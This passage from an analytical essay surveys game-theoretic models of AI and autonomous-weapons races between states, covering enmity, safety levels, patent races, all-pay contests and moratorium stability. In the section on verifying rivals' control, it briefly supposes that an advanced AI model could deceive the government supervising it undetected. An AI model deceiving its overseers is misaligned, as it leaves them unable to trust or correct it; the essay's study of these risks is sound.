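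With a 10 per cent chance of disaster and a 40 per cent chance that the trailing state wins, *σ*₁ is 0.5 and the trailing state gambles if its enmity is above 0.2. If its chance of winning is only 5 per cent, it gambles only if its enmity is above 0.67. A state that is unlikely to win therefore waits even if its enmity is fairly high.

In the full model the trailing state might catch up, and the leading state may deploy too, but the result still depends on the product *e*(1 − *σ*₁). Stafford and colleagues prove this for cases in which *δ*₁ is low, *δ*₀ is intermediate, and learning is either slow enough or fast enough:

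| *e*(1 − *σ*₁) | What the trailing state does | When the risk of disaster is higher |
|---|---|---|
| At most 2*δ*₁ | Waits, like its rival, until one of them masters the technology | There is no risk |
| Between 2*δ*₁ and a threshold | Waits until it catches up | After it catches up |
| Above the threshold | Deploys while still behind | While it is still behind |

In the last case, catching up reduces the risk because a better-informed state can get the same performance from a version it understands better. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, a smaller gap always lowers the upper limit on safety. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, helping the trailing state catch up may raise or lower the shared risk, depending on enmity and how capable that state already is.

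These results describe the equilibrium with the least risk, and real states might settle on a riskier one. Stafford and colleagues also tried a version in which a disaster harms only the state that causes it. Their main results still held, although a state no longer had reason to deploy early just to keep its rival from causing a disaster.

Making the technology safer can bring the trailing state back into the race. In one example with an enmity of 0.3, both states deploy their most powerful versions when *δ*₀ is below about 17 per cent. Between 17 and 20 per cent, there is an equilibrium in which the trailing state waits. Above 20 per cent, there is an equilibrium in which the leading state also waits, and the states use a less powerful version if they draw level. An improvement that cut *δ*₀ from 18 to 16 per cent would therefore increase the total risk.

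Higher enmity, by contrast, never makes the race safer in this model. Stafford and colleagues suggest that outside countries may do better to reduce enmity, for instance by creating institutions that build trust, than to help one side widen or close the gap.

### Fear, standards and tolerance

A government that "values human control" may fear a disaster, may have ethical standards that rule out some weapons whatever the consequences, or may tolerate its rival's victory. Neither model treats these as separate variables. The next table adds them to Armstrong and colleagues' model as another worked extension. The gap is 0.3, and each state's enmity is 0.6 unless the table lists another value.

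| Change | Winner's safety level, at the top of the range |
|---|---|
| None | 0.5 |
| Trailing state values a disaster at −0.5 instead of 0 | 0.75 |
| Trailing state refuses to go below a safety level of 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Trailing state values its rival's safe victory at 0.6 instead of 0.4 | 0.75 |
| Trailing state values its rival's safe victory at 0.1 because it abhors the rival's weapons | 0.33 |
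| Leading state refuses to go below a safety level of 0.6 | Just under 0.3 |

Greater fear of disaster works like lower enmity. It widens the difference in value between the trailing state's own victory and a disaster from 1 to 1.5, while the difference between its own victory and its rival's stays at 0.6. Losing to the rival is therefore less bad relative to a disaster, and effective enmity falls from 0.6 to 0.6/1.5 = 0.4.

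An ethical standard differs because the trailing state may still want to undercut but refuses to. If it never goes below 0.4, the leading state can safely choose 0.7. In Wilmes's simulation, by contrast, stricter standards only raised staffing costs, without preventing any disasters.

A trailing state's strong commitment to human control can also make the race more dangerous. A state that insists on a human decision before every strike may find it intolerable for a rival with autonomous weapons to dominate the world. Its enmity then rises to 0.9, which puts more pressure on the rival to give up control, and the winner's safety level falls to 0.33.

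The last row of the table shows the danger of strict standards in the leading state. Its safety level of 0.6 is above the 0.5 that the trailing state will tolerate, so the trailing state undercuts it and wins with a safety level just under 0.3. The leading state can keep its standards without being undercut only if the trailing state's enmity is 0.5 or less.

Fear of disaster can also speed up a race if a state believes it is more careful than its rival. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* calls this extra reason to deploy first a "saviour premium". It equals the loss from a disaster multiplied by the amount by which the state thinks its own chance of deploying safely exceeds its rival's.

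Suppose that deployment costs 1, the winner takes the whole prize, and a state puts its own chance of deploying safely at 80 per cent and its rival's at 70. If a disaster costs nothing, the state wants to deploy first once the prize is worth 1.25. If a disaster costs 5, a prize of 0.625 is enough. When the two estimates are swapped, the same increase in the cost of disaster makes the state more patient, raising the prize it requires from 1.43 to 2.14. The paper finds the saviour's reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, and governments that consider themselves responsible powers may well reason the same way.

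Some experimental evidence suggests that fear of disaster matters less than these models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, participants raced in pairs and chose in each round between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps. Unsafe moves raised a player's own risk of a setback if that player won or tied. Participants' unsafe choices did not differ significantly between races in which this risk could reach 60 per cent and races in which it could reach 90 per cent. Measures of their attitudes to risk did not predict their choices.

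Position in the race seemed to matter more, with players who were behind more inclined to choose the unsafe move. But the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance. In the main regressions, the effect of position was barely significant when the regressions accounted for first-round choices (*p* = 0.048) and not significant when they did not (*p* = 0.113). The participants were also playing a game and did not risk losing a war.

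### Should a state want its rival to keep human control?

Fujimoto and Benz suggest that the best form of arms control might be for each nation to insist that its adversaries keep their military systems under human control. A nation could insist on this without trusting the people in charge on the other side, as long as it thinks that machines pursuing military objectives without compassion would be worse.

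In September 1983, a Soviet computer and satellite system reported five American missiles on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, declared it a false alarm instead of following the procedure for passing on the warning. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected from clouds. The United States was safer that night because its rival had left the judgement to a man who could disobey. This one case does not show that people usually judge better than machines, and an officer who trusted the system more might have passed the warning on.

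In the worked example, the leading state benefits if its rival keeps control. If the trailing state refuses to go below 0.4, the leading state's payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.7. The trailing state's payoff from losing also rises, from 0.2 to 0.28, because the leading state no longer has to cut safety to stay ahead. The trailing state would therefore benefit from giving up its ability to undercut, provided the leading state knew it had done so.

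A trailing state may also want the leading state to keep control for selfish reasons. When the leading state refuses to let control fall below 0.6, the trailing state wins the race and its payoff rises from 0.2 to almost 0.3, while the leading state's falls from 0.5 to about 0.12. The leading state would therefore have good reason to be suspicious if its rival urged it to adopt strict standards but accepted none itself.

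Schwartz and Horowitz found that automation can make nuclear threats more credible, which *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) describes as troubling for crisis stability. This gives a state another reason to want its rival to maintain control, but the added credibility also gives the rival a reason to refuse.

### What if nobody can observe the rival's valuation?

A leading state cannot see its rival's enmity the way it can count missiles. Suppose it must commit to a safety level before the trailing state acts, the gap is 0.3, and the trailing state's enmity is either 0.4 (tolerant) or 0.6 (hostile). With a safety level of 0.5, the leading state wins against either rival. A level of 0.75 gives it a better result against a tolerant rival, but a hostile one would undercut it and win with a level just under 0.45.

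If the leading state's enmity is 0.6, its payoff from losing in this way is about 0.18, and it should choose 0.75 only if it is at least 56 per cent sure that its rival is tolerant. With an enmity of 1 it would need to be 67 per cent sure, and with an enmity of 0.4 only 48 per cent. The leading state's enmity therefore affects its choice when it doesn't know the trailing state's enmity, although it had no effect when each state knew the other's.

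The leading state cannot find out whether the trailing state is tolerant or hostile by asking, because either type would say that it values human control. A tolerant state wants the leading state to know that it is tolerant, because its payoff is then 0.45 instead of 0.3. A hostile state also wants to be thought tolerant, because it can then undercut a careful leading state and get almost 0.45 instead of 0.2.

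*Information Hazards in AI Races* points out that a state that overestimates its rival's technology may also raise the risk by investing too much in capability.

The leading state would not need to know its rival's motives if it could verify a minimum level of control. In the example with a minimum of 0.4, both states gained even though the trailing state's enmity stayed at 0.6. Fujimoto and Benz describe how arms inspectors solved a similar problem under a Cold War missile treaty, using neutron measurements to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. They know of no comparable test for whether an advanced AI model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. A government also could not detect deception by a model it was supervising, so it could not honestly assure its rival that people were in control.

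## Why can a race continue when one side has a winning strategy?

A race might continue even if the leading state knew everything about its rival and could beat it whatever the rival did. Economists studied this problem in the 1980s with models of patent races, in which two firms pay for research and only the first to finish gets the patent. In the simplest of these models, the race ends almost at once because a firm that sees it cannot win gives up.

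### When the trailing state drops out

In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985), two players take turns moving towards a finishing line. They pay for every move, and the first to cross the line wins the whole prize. *Patent Races and Market Structure* (Vickers, 1985) solves the model by dividing the course into zones.

Suppose that victory is worth 11 to the leading state and 7 to the trailing state (these numbers are not from Vickers). Moving 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 steps in one turn costs 1, 3, 6, 10 or 15, so each extra step in a turn costs more than the one before. If it had to, the leading state would pay to finish in one turn from up to 4 steps away, and the trailing state from up to 3. Those distances are the limits of zone 1. A state is in zone 2 if it can afford to move into zone 1 in one turn and then finish one step at a time. Later zones are defined in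 the same way.

| Zone | Leading state's distance from the line | Trailing state's distance from the line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 4 | Up to 3 |
| 2 | 5 to 7 | 4 or 5 |
| 3 | 8 or 9 | 6 |
| 4 | 10 | 7 |
| 5 | 11 | – |

The state in the lower-numbered zone wins, and the other drops out. If both are in the same zone, the state that moves next wins.

Suppose the leading state is 4 steps from the finish line and the trailing state is 5. The trailing state could spend 3 to move two steps and get within one turn of winning. The leading state would then spend 10 to jump the last 4 steps, since victory is worth 11, and the trailing state would have wasted its 3. The trailing state foresees this and stays where it is, so the leading state can finish one step at a time for a total of only 4. Harris and Vickers find that the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival.

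In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues found that even a tiny head start can keep a rival out of a race. In their first model, a firm's chance of making the discovery rises with its experience, and neither firm can gain experience faster than the other. Research loses money at first and becomes profitable later, and both firms would expect a loss if they both continued until the discovery. The leading firm is the first to reach the point where continuing is profitable even against an active rival. It will not quit after that, so the trailing firm would have to. The trailing firm can foresee this, so it never starts, even though its chance of making the discovery might have been almost as good as the leader's.

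These results depend on several assumptions. Each side sees the other's progress and knows how much the other values victory. The trailing side cannot overtake while the leading side keeps going. The prize is too small to make competing to the end worthwhile for both sides, and whoever finishes first keeps it for good.

### How overtaking brings the race back

Fudenberg and colleagues then split the research into two stages, the first of which ends with a chance breakthrough. In a military race, the breakthrough might be software that recognises targets reliably, and the second stage might be turning that software into a usable weapon.

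Suppose the finished weapon is worth 100, and a state in the second stage spends 10 a year and finishes at a rate of 20 per cent a year. With a discount rate of 5 per cent, being alone in the second stage is worth (0.2 × 100 − 10)/(0.05 + 0.2) = 40. If both states are in the second stage, being there is worth (0.2 × 100 − 10)/(0.05 + 0.4), or about 22, to each.

If each state makes the breakthrough at a rate of 10 per cent a year, the chance of reaching the second stage alone is worth 0.1 × 40 = 4 a year. Once the rival has reached that stage, the chance of catching up is worth only about 2.2 a year. If first-stage research costs 3 a year, both states compete until one makes the breakthrough, and then the other quits. If it costs 2 a year, neither quits until one of them has the weapon.

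In this example, experience doesn't affect the chance of a breakthrough. When it does, Fudenberg and colleagues find that the trailing side may quit at the start, quit after a certain time, or stay in unless its rival makes an early breakthrough.

Hidden progress can also keep the trailing side in the race. In their third model, the firms see each other's position only at the end of each period. Suppose moving one step in a period subtracts 1 from a state's payoff, moving two steps subtracts 4, and winning adds 20. The leading state is one step from the finish line and the trailing state is two steps away. If both reach the line in the same period, the one further ahead wins, and if they are level, each has an even chance of winning.

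Here the leading state has a winning strategy, because the trailing state cannot catch up if the leading state moves two steps. But if the trailing state were sure the leading state would move two steps, it would quit, and the leading state could then save 3 by moving only one. If the trailing state expected one step, it would move two and force a tie. In equilibrium, therefore, both choose at random. The leading state moves one step with 40 per cent probability, and the trailing state tries to catch up with 30 per cent probability. They tie 12 per cent of the time, and the leading state loses 6 per cent of the time.

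A state two or more steps behind its rival drops out because, at best, it would end the period one step behind, where it expects to gain nothing. If the states could see each other's progress twice as often, a lead half as large would make the trailing state quit.

A trailing state can also gamble. *Hail Mary Pass* (2023) models a race in which each side can make steady progress or take a risky move. The trailing side takes the risky move, however poor the average return, because steady progress would leave it behind. It drops out only once its rival has a substantial lead. A state in this position might rush an untested weapon into service even if it expected the weapon to perform poorly.

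### A contest in which both sides pay

A single round of spending can show why a state may not use a winning strategy. In an all-pay contest, the side that spends more takes the prize, and neither side gets its spending back. Suppose the prize is worth 10 to the leading state and 6 to the trailing state, both choose their spending at the same time, and the leading state wins ties.

The trailing state will never spend more than 6, so the leading state can be sure of victory by spending 6, which leaves it with 10 − 6 = 4. A rival willing to spend at a loss could still outspend it, so this strategy works only against a rival that weighs its costs.

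If the leading state always spent 6, the trailing state would spend nothing. The leading state would then do better to cut its spending almost to zero, which would give the trailing state a reason to outspend it. No pair of fixed amounts is an equilibrium, so each state has to vary its spending unpredictably, in a way that ensures the other can't do better by changing its strategy.

The leading state's expected payoff in equilibrium is 4, the amount it can get by spending 6. Its expected payoff must also be 4 if it spends almost nothing, in which case it wins only if the trailing state stays out. So 10 times the probability that the trailing state stays out must equal 4, and the probability is 40 per cent.

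Staying out gives the trailing state a payoff of zero, so every other amount it might spend must also give it zero. If it spends *y*, its expected payoff is 6 times the probability that the leading state spends less than *y*, minus *y*. For this to be zero, the probability must be *y*/6. The leading state is therefore equally likely to spend any amount from 0 to 6 and spends 3 on average.

If the leading state spends *x*, it wins whenever the trailing state spends *x* or less. For its payoff to be 4 at every *x*, its probability of winning must be (4 + *x*)/10, which rises steadily from 40 per cent when *x* is zero to 100 per cent when *x* is 6. The trailing state must therefore spend nothing 40 per cent of the time. The other 60 per cent of the time it competes, and it too is equally likely to spend any amount from 0 to 6, so its average spending is 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. When it competes, each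 state is equally likely to spend more, so the trailing state wins half of those contests, or 30 per cent of all contests.

*The All-Pay Auction with Complete Information* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1990) describes all the equilibria of contests like this one. According to *The Role of the Second Prize in All-Pay Auctions*, when one side values victory more than anyone else does, only that side expects to gain. In the example, the trailing state wins 30 per cent of contests for a prize worth 6, so its average winnings of 1.8 equal its average spending.

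The leading state gets 4 whether it varies its spending or guarantees victory by spending 6, so it would gain nothing by publicly committing to that amount, even though the trailing state would then stay out. The commitment would also raise total spending from an average of 4.8 to 6.

The random choices can stand for a rival's uncertainty. Governments do not set defence budgets at random, but a rival often cannot predict how much of a budget will go to a secret programme or how well the money will be spent.

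If victory were worth 20 to the leading state instead of 10, its average spending would still be 3. The trailing state would stay out 70 per cent of the time and spend only 0.9 on average. Greater determination in the leading state would therefore reduce its rival's average spending without changing its own.

### How large a head start ends the race?

Suppose the leading state starts with software, data or weapons worth *h* units of spending. The trailing state must then spend more than *h* to have any chance of winning. The leading state can guarantee victory by adding 6 − *h*, which leaves it with a payoff of 4 + *h*. It must get the same payoff when it adds nothing, so the trailing state stays out with probability (4 + *h*)/10.

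When the trailing state competes, it is equally likely to spend any amount from *h* to 6. The leading state adds nothing with probability *h*/6, and otherwise is equally likely to add any amount up to 6 − *h*.

| Head start | Trailing state stays out | Trailing state's average spending | Leading state's average new spending | Trailing state wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 1.8 | 3.0 | 30% |
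| 2 | 60% | 1.6 | 1.3 | 27% |
| 4 | 80% | 1.0 | 0.3 | 17% |
| 6 or more | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The race ends once the head start is worth at least 6, because the trailing state would then have to spend more than victory is worth to it. A smaller head start only reduces spending. With a head start of 4, the leading state still loses one contest in six, and the trailing state spends three times as much on average. An observer who compared only new spending might therefore blame the trailing state for the race.

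In Richardson's arms race model, a head start had no effect on where the two states ended up, and in the first model of Fudenberg and colleagues, any head start was enough to end the race. A head start has an intermediate effect here because the leading state cannot see its rival's spending in time to respond.

### Why a winnable race goes on

The models suggest four distinct reasons for a race to continue although one side can win it.

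| Reason | Model | What would end the race |
|---|---|---|
| The leading state has to keep up the threat that deters its rival | The race with zones | A threat that lasts without further spending |
| Making sure of victory is costly | The all-pay contest and the race with hidden progress | A head start so large that victory needs no new spending |
| The trailing state gains by competing, even if it will probably lose | Vickers's race in several stages | A cost of competing that exceeds what it can hope to gain |
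| Victory does not end the competition | A sequence of races | A victory that the loser can never reverse |

In the race with zones, the trailing state drops out because the leading state could jump 4 steps in one turn if challenged. Suppose cuts to the leading state's forces reduce its longest jump to 3 steps. The leading state is again 4 steps from the line, the trailing state is 5 steps away, and it is the trailing state's turn. The trailing state moves two steps at a cost of 3, which puts it within one turn of winning. The leading state can no longer finish first, so it gives up, and the trailing state walks the last three steps for another 3. It wins a prize worth 7 at a total cost of 6. If the leading state had paid to keep its 4-step jump, the trailing state would have dropped out, even though the leading state never expected to make that jump.

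A head start can also lose value, as old software does when the other side learns to counter it. In the all-pay contest, a head start of 6 keeps the trailing state out. If it loses a tenth of its value in a year, it falls to 5.4, and the trailing state competes again with 6 per cent probability. The leading state could prevent this by spending 0.6 a year, but it would be tempted to save the money if its rival were certain to stay out.

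The trailing state may also have good reason to continue even when it is likely to lose. Vickers models a race in several stages. Each state finishes its current stage at a rate that depends on its effort, and the cost of effort rises with its square. When the leading state has one stage left and the trailing state has two, the leading state wins about 80 per cent of the time, but the trailing state still expects a gain worth about 8 per cent of the prize after costs. When the trailing state has three stages left and the leading state has one, the trailing state wins about 6 per cent of the time and expects a gain of 1.4 per cent of the prize.

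The side without a winning strategy never drops out in this model because the first small amount of effort costs almost nothing. The model therefore fits cheap military programmes, such as adapting commercial software for drones, better than programmes that need a new chip factory or fleet before they can make any progress.

In *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), by Harris and Vickers, the leading side makes the greater effort, and both sides try harder as the gap narrows. So if the trailing side gets lucky and narrows the gap, a race that seemed to be ending may intensify.

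A state that has no hope of winning may still be able to stop its rival. Vickers studies a race in which one player only wants to prevent the other's victory. Suppose the leading state is 10 steps from the finish line, the trailing state is 12 steps away, and the trailing state would lose 7 if its rival won. In an ordinary race, the trailing state would drop out, because even moving to the finish line one step at a time would reduce its payoff by 12.

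If the trailing state moves next, though, it can spend 6 to jump three steps. From there it can respond to any advance that would be worthwhile for the leading state, so the leading state gives up and neither finishes. A trailing state that feared a rival's autonomous weapons more than it wanted its own might compete just to block the rival. It could then stop advancing, but it would have to remain able to respond.

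### If the first to finish does not win for good

Nearly all of these models assume that the first state to finish wins for good. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in 1949, yet their nuclear race went on for decades afterwards. A permanent win is more plausible if the winner can use its lead to stop its rival from catching up, as it might with an AI system that could disable the rival's programme. The assumption is poor for drones and targeting software, which other countries can copy, steal or learn to counter.

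Victory may depend on getting far enough ahead rather than reaching a fixed finishing line. Vickers models this as a tug-of-war, won by the first side to lead by a given number of stages. Both sides keep making some effort until one has won, but the trailing side's effort soon becomes small. If a lead of three stages wins, a state one stage ahead goes on to win about 81 per cent of the time, and a state two stages ahead about 96 per cent. The contest can still last a long time if the lead keeps changing hands.

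Vickers also considers a sequence of races, each for a better technology than any before it. The firm willing to pay more wins each race, and the loser keeps its old technology. The leading firm may win every time or the lead may alternate, depending on how the firms compete in the market.

Suppose a state one generation ahead gets a payoff of 6 and its rival gets 3. Winning the next race would put the leading state two generations ahead, or the trailing state one generation ahead. The next table compares what each state would pay to win if it considered only the next round. Vickers's firms look further ahead.

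| Payoffs when the gap is two generations | Leading state would pay up to | Trailing state would pay up to | Who wins the next race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 for the leading state, 2 for the trailing state | 8 − 3 = 5 | 6 − 2 = 4 | The leading state |
| 7 for the leading state, 1 for the trailing state | 7 − 3 = 4 | 6 − 1 = 5 | The trailing state |

In the first row, widening the gap raises the two states' combined payoff from 9 to 10, perhaps because a clear superiority deters war. The leading state then moves further ahead, but must outbid its rival to do so. In the second row, a wider gap lowers the combined payoff to 8, perhaps because it makes a preventive attack more likely. The trailing state then has more to gain and takes the lead. If one state's gain always equaled the other's loss, both states would be willing to pay the same amount.

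A state that already has a dominant weapon may also have less reason to develop the next one. Vickers describes a model by Reinganum in which the winner of each innovation race has a monopoly until the next innovation. The current monopolist invests less in the next innovation than each challenger does, because its own innovation would partly replace the profits it already earns.

Two recent models have no finish line. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, each firm's profit at every moment rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's, and development has no direct cost. A trailing firm therefore gains from improving even if it stays in second place. Even in the equilibrium where the firms show restraint, the trailing firm always develops at full speed, while the leading firm may pause until its rival or safety research catches up. The players are firms, though the paper suggests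 the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives firms similar continuing profits but assumes that a firm that stops cannot start again. Advancing the most capable technology risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, both will have stopped by the time the proportional gain from continuing alone no longer exceeds the risk. For example, if another year of development would raise a firm's profits by 8 per cent with its rival stopped, and carry a 5 per cent risk of disaster, both firms could still be racing. Once the gain had fallen to 5 per cent, a firm could stop knowing that its rival would stop too, even though neither had won.

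## Which payoffs make restraint rational for both states?

In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms can stop racing once each would risk more than it would gain by continuing alone. Three recent models of races between states differ on whether the threat of a worse disaster makes stopping more likely. In one, a severe enough threat leads both states to pause. In another, it makes a joint pause possible but never certain, and in the third it makes no difference. The models differ mainly in what a state achieves by holding back while its rival continues.

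### When is a moratorium stable?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* assigns a state a payoff of 1 for winning and 1 − *W* for losing, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control of its system, both states' payoffs fall by *C*. The probability of losing control is 15 per cent if the winner raced and zero if it paused work on superintelligence.

When both states make the same choice, the leading state wins with probability *P* = 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/*σ*)), where Δ is the capability gap and *σ* is uncertainty. Racing while the other state pauses adds 0.15 to a state's capability. If Δ and *σ* are both 0.1, the leading state wins 73 per cent of the time when both make the same choice, 92 per cent when only it races and 38 per cent when only the trailing state races.

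The next table applies the paper's formulas to two values of the cost of losing control. The winner's advantage is 1, so the loser gets nothing. The leading state's payoff comes first.

| | *C* = 2 | *C* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.73, 0.27 | 0.73, 0.27 |
| Only the trailing state races | 0.19, 0.34 | 0.10, 0.25 |
| Only the leading state races | 0.51, −0.20 | 0.37, −0.34 |
| Both race | 0.32, −0.07 | 0.17, −0.22 |

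When *C* is 3, a moratorium is stable. The trailing state gets 0.27 if it keeps to the moratorium and 0.25 if it breaks it, and the leading state has even less reason to break it. But mutual racing is stable too, because neither state would pause alone.

When *C* is 2, the trailing state can raise its payoff from 0.27 to 0.34 by racing. The leading state then races too, because it gets 0.32 by racing and 0.19 by pausing. Both end up worse off than under a moratorium, which the leading state would have been willing to keep.

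In general, a moratorium is stable if

*C* ≥ (*W*/0.15) × (1 − exp(−0.15/*σ*)) × *P* − 1

In this example the threshold is about 2.8. Above about 4.3, the leading state pauses even if its rival races, and a moratorium becomes the only equilibrium. The paper divides the possible outcomes into four "worlds", whose boundaries depend on the capability gap:

| Capability gap | Both race (Preemption) | Only the trailing state races (Subversion) | Both pause or both race (Trust) | Both pause (Safe Harmony) |
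|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | *C* below 1.6 | – | 1.6 to 8.9 | Above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | *C* below 2.8 | – | 2.8 to 4.3 | Above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | *C* below 1.4 | 1.4 to 3.6 | – | Above 3.6 |

In the paper's formulas, a moratorium becomes possible at the lowest *C* when the two states are evenly matched, because a state that is not behind has less to gain by cheating. The paper nonetheless describes the temptation to race as strongest in that case. Mistrust could still cause a race between evenly matched states until *C* reached 8.9.

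A moratorium is easier to sustain when the winner's advantage, *W*, is smaller. With a gap of 0.1, reducing *W* from 1 to 0.7 lowers the threshold from 2.8 to 1.65. Keeping *W* at 1 and raising *σ* from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers it to 1.2. The paper describes *σ* as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in its formulas one of the two states always wins, and a higher *σ* makes a lead in capability less decisive.

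The thresholds are also sensitive to the 15 per cent risk from racing. The paper bases this figure on surveys in which 38 to 51 per cent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome. Median estimates for human extinction are closer to 5 per cent. If racing carried a risk of only 5 per cent, *C* would have to be about 4.8 for a moratorium to be stable. The moratorium in this model is temporary, since one of the pausing states eventually wins safely. The model would need a separate payoff for a permanent ban, under which nobody wins.

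*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that governments increasingly fear losing control, which would make a moratorium more likely. It cites the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, in which 28 countries raised concerns about catastrophic risks, and a poll in which 61 per cent of Americans said AI threatened humanity. This evidence shows that people are worried, but not that governments fear a disaster two or three times as much as they want to win. Governments may also see a larger advantage in winning than before, and the paper quotes Donald Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

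### A race to artificial general intelligence

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), models two countries with equal capabilities. Each either develops AGI at a baseline pace or accelerates by putting less effort into reducing risk. The country that develops AGI first gets *A*, and the other gets *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country is first with probability *x*, which is below a half. Both countries lose *c* if either accelerates, even if the slower one is first.

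Suppose that *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.25 (these numbers are not from the report). Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50 to 75 per cent, which is worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) = 2 before subtracting *c*.

| What a country and its rival do | Country's payoff if *c* = 1 | Country's payoff if *c* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the country accelerates | 7 | 5 |
| Neither accelerates | 6 | 6 |
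| Both accelerate | 5 | 3 |
| Only the rival accelerates | 3 | 1 |

When *c* is below 2, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and both accelerate. When *c* is above 2, they are in a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game.

Both countries accelerating is an equilibrium whatever the value of *c*. If one country is sure that its rival will accelerate, it will lose *c* whatever it does, and accelerating still gains it 2. But a larger *c* reduces the trust that restraint requires. A country does better by holding back if it thinks the probability that its rival will do so is at least 2/*c*, which is 67 per cent when *c* is 3 and 10 per cent when *c* is 20.

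Abraham and colleagues list several assumptions that would change the result. Being second might be better than being first, for example because a country could copy its rival's system and avoid the rival's mistakes. In their equations, neither country would then want to accelerate. Haste might also cause small accidents that turn the public against AI and slow development. If such accidents raised *x* from 0.25 to 0.4, accelerating alone would be worth only 0.8, and a *c* of 1 would be enough to make mutual restraint stable.

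The risk might also grow when the second country accelerates. Suppose *c* is 3 if one country accelerates and 6 if both do. A country facing an accelerating rival then gets 0 by accelerating too and 1 by holding back. Holding back is then best whatever the rival does, so racing by both countries is no longer an equilibrium.

The two states may also differ in how much they would lose in a disaster. Suppose the trailing state would lose 1 and the leading state 3. The trailing state accelerates whatever its rival does. The leading state then gets 3 by accelerating and 1 by holding back, so it accelerates too, even though it would lose more in a disaster. Restraint therefore depends on the state that would lose less. In the version with equal payoffs, restraint also requires both states to agree about the danger, and Abraham and colleagues warn that they may disagree even when they have the same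 information.

### Why a state may deploy at an expected loss

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* considers a later decision, when a state already has an AGI system that it could deploy. The system is worth *V* and costs *I* to deploy, and it is safe with probability *π*. The state that deploys second gets a share *S* of the value. If the system is unsafe, each state suffers damage of *D*. The expected payoffs are:

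Deploying first: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

Letting the rival deploy first: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

Suppose that *V* is 10, *I* is 4, *π* is 0.8, *D* is 50 and *S* is zero. A state expects 8 − 10 − 4 = −6 if it deploys first and −10 if its rival does, so it would rather deploy first, even at a loss. Because the expected damage is the same in both cases, the state deploys first whenever *V* is above 5, however large *D* is.

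This differs from the value at which a state would deploy if it had no rival to fear, and from the value at which deployment would benefit the two states as a whole:

| Damage to each state (*D*) | Value at which a state deploys to beat its rival | Value at which it expects to break even | Value at which the two states together break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 50 | 5 | 17.5 | 30 |
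| 100 | 5 | 30 | 55 |

The paper calls the range between the first two values the "suicide region". It runs from 5 to 17.5 when *D* is 50 and from 5 to 30 when *D* is 100. The social threshold is higher still because it includes the damage to the rival, which a deploying state ignores. Even a state that deployed only when it would not lose by doing so would deploy too early for the two states together.

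Safety improves with research time according to the formula *π* = 1 − exp(−*λτ*), where *τ* is the number of years and *λ* the rate of learning. If *λ* is 0.2, *π* reaches 80 per cent after about eight years. Five more years would raise it to 93 per cent and lower the private break-even value from 17.5 to about 8.3. A system worth 10 would then be worth deploying for the state itself, but it would have to be worth about 12.3 to justify deployment for the two states together.

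The calculation leaves out the possibility that neither state deploys. If both would then get zero, each would prefer that to deploying first, which has an expected payoff of −6. In the suicide region, a state therefore does better by deploying only if it expects its rival to deploy. The paper argues that the race has already begun and that each state should take its rival's acceleration for granted. The suicide region result therefore applies to states that have given up on mutual restraint, and it does not prove that restraint was impossible.

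One of the paper's two proposals for removing the region is for a regulator to make the deploying state post money that it would lose if it deployed an unsafe system. The penalty would have to be 2*D*, or 100 in the example, to match the social threshold. According to the paper, nobody could post twice the cost of a global catastrophe, although a smaller sum would still help. Rival states also have no obvious regulator to collect the money.

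Alternatively, the states could share the prize. In the example, the state that deploys second would need about 42 per cent of the value for restraint to be rational, and with an equal split neither state would hurry to be first. However, the winner would have to keep its promise to share after winning, when the loser might have no means of enforcing it.

### The assumption that divides the models

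The models also differ in timing and in how they calculate the chance of winning, which makes their results hard to compare. The next table therefore applies each model's rule about disaster to the first example in this section, with a gap of 0.1, a *σ* of 0.1 and a winner's advantage of 1. Only the condition for avoiding the 15 per cent risk changes.

| What removes the risk | Model that uses this rule | *C* at which a moratorium becomes stable | *C* at which it is the only equilibrium |
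|---|---|---|---|
| The winner paused | *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| Both states paused | Abraham and colleagues | 1.7 | Never |
| Nothing | *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* | Never | Never |

If the risk depends only on the winner's choice, a state that pauses alone still has some chance of winning safely, and a large enough *C* makes that chance worth taking. If both states must pause to remove the risk, pausing alone protects no one. A moratorium then becomes stable at a lower *C*, because a state that breaks it creates the risk even if it loses the race. If nothing removes the risk, pausing only reduces a state's chance of winning.

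The winner's rule is most plausible if the winner can stop all other projects. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* acknowledges that a losing state might go on to build its own superintelligence, in which case one careful winner would not be enough. The rule that nothing removes the risk holds only if the rival is certain to deploy and is exactly as careful as the state itself. If a state thinks its rival is either more careful or less careful than itself, the size of the disaster matters again, through the saviour premium.

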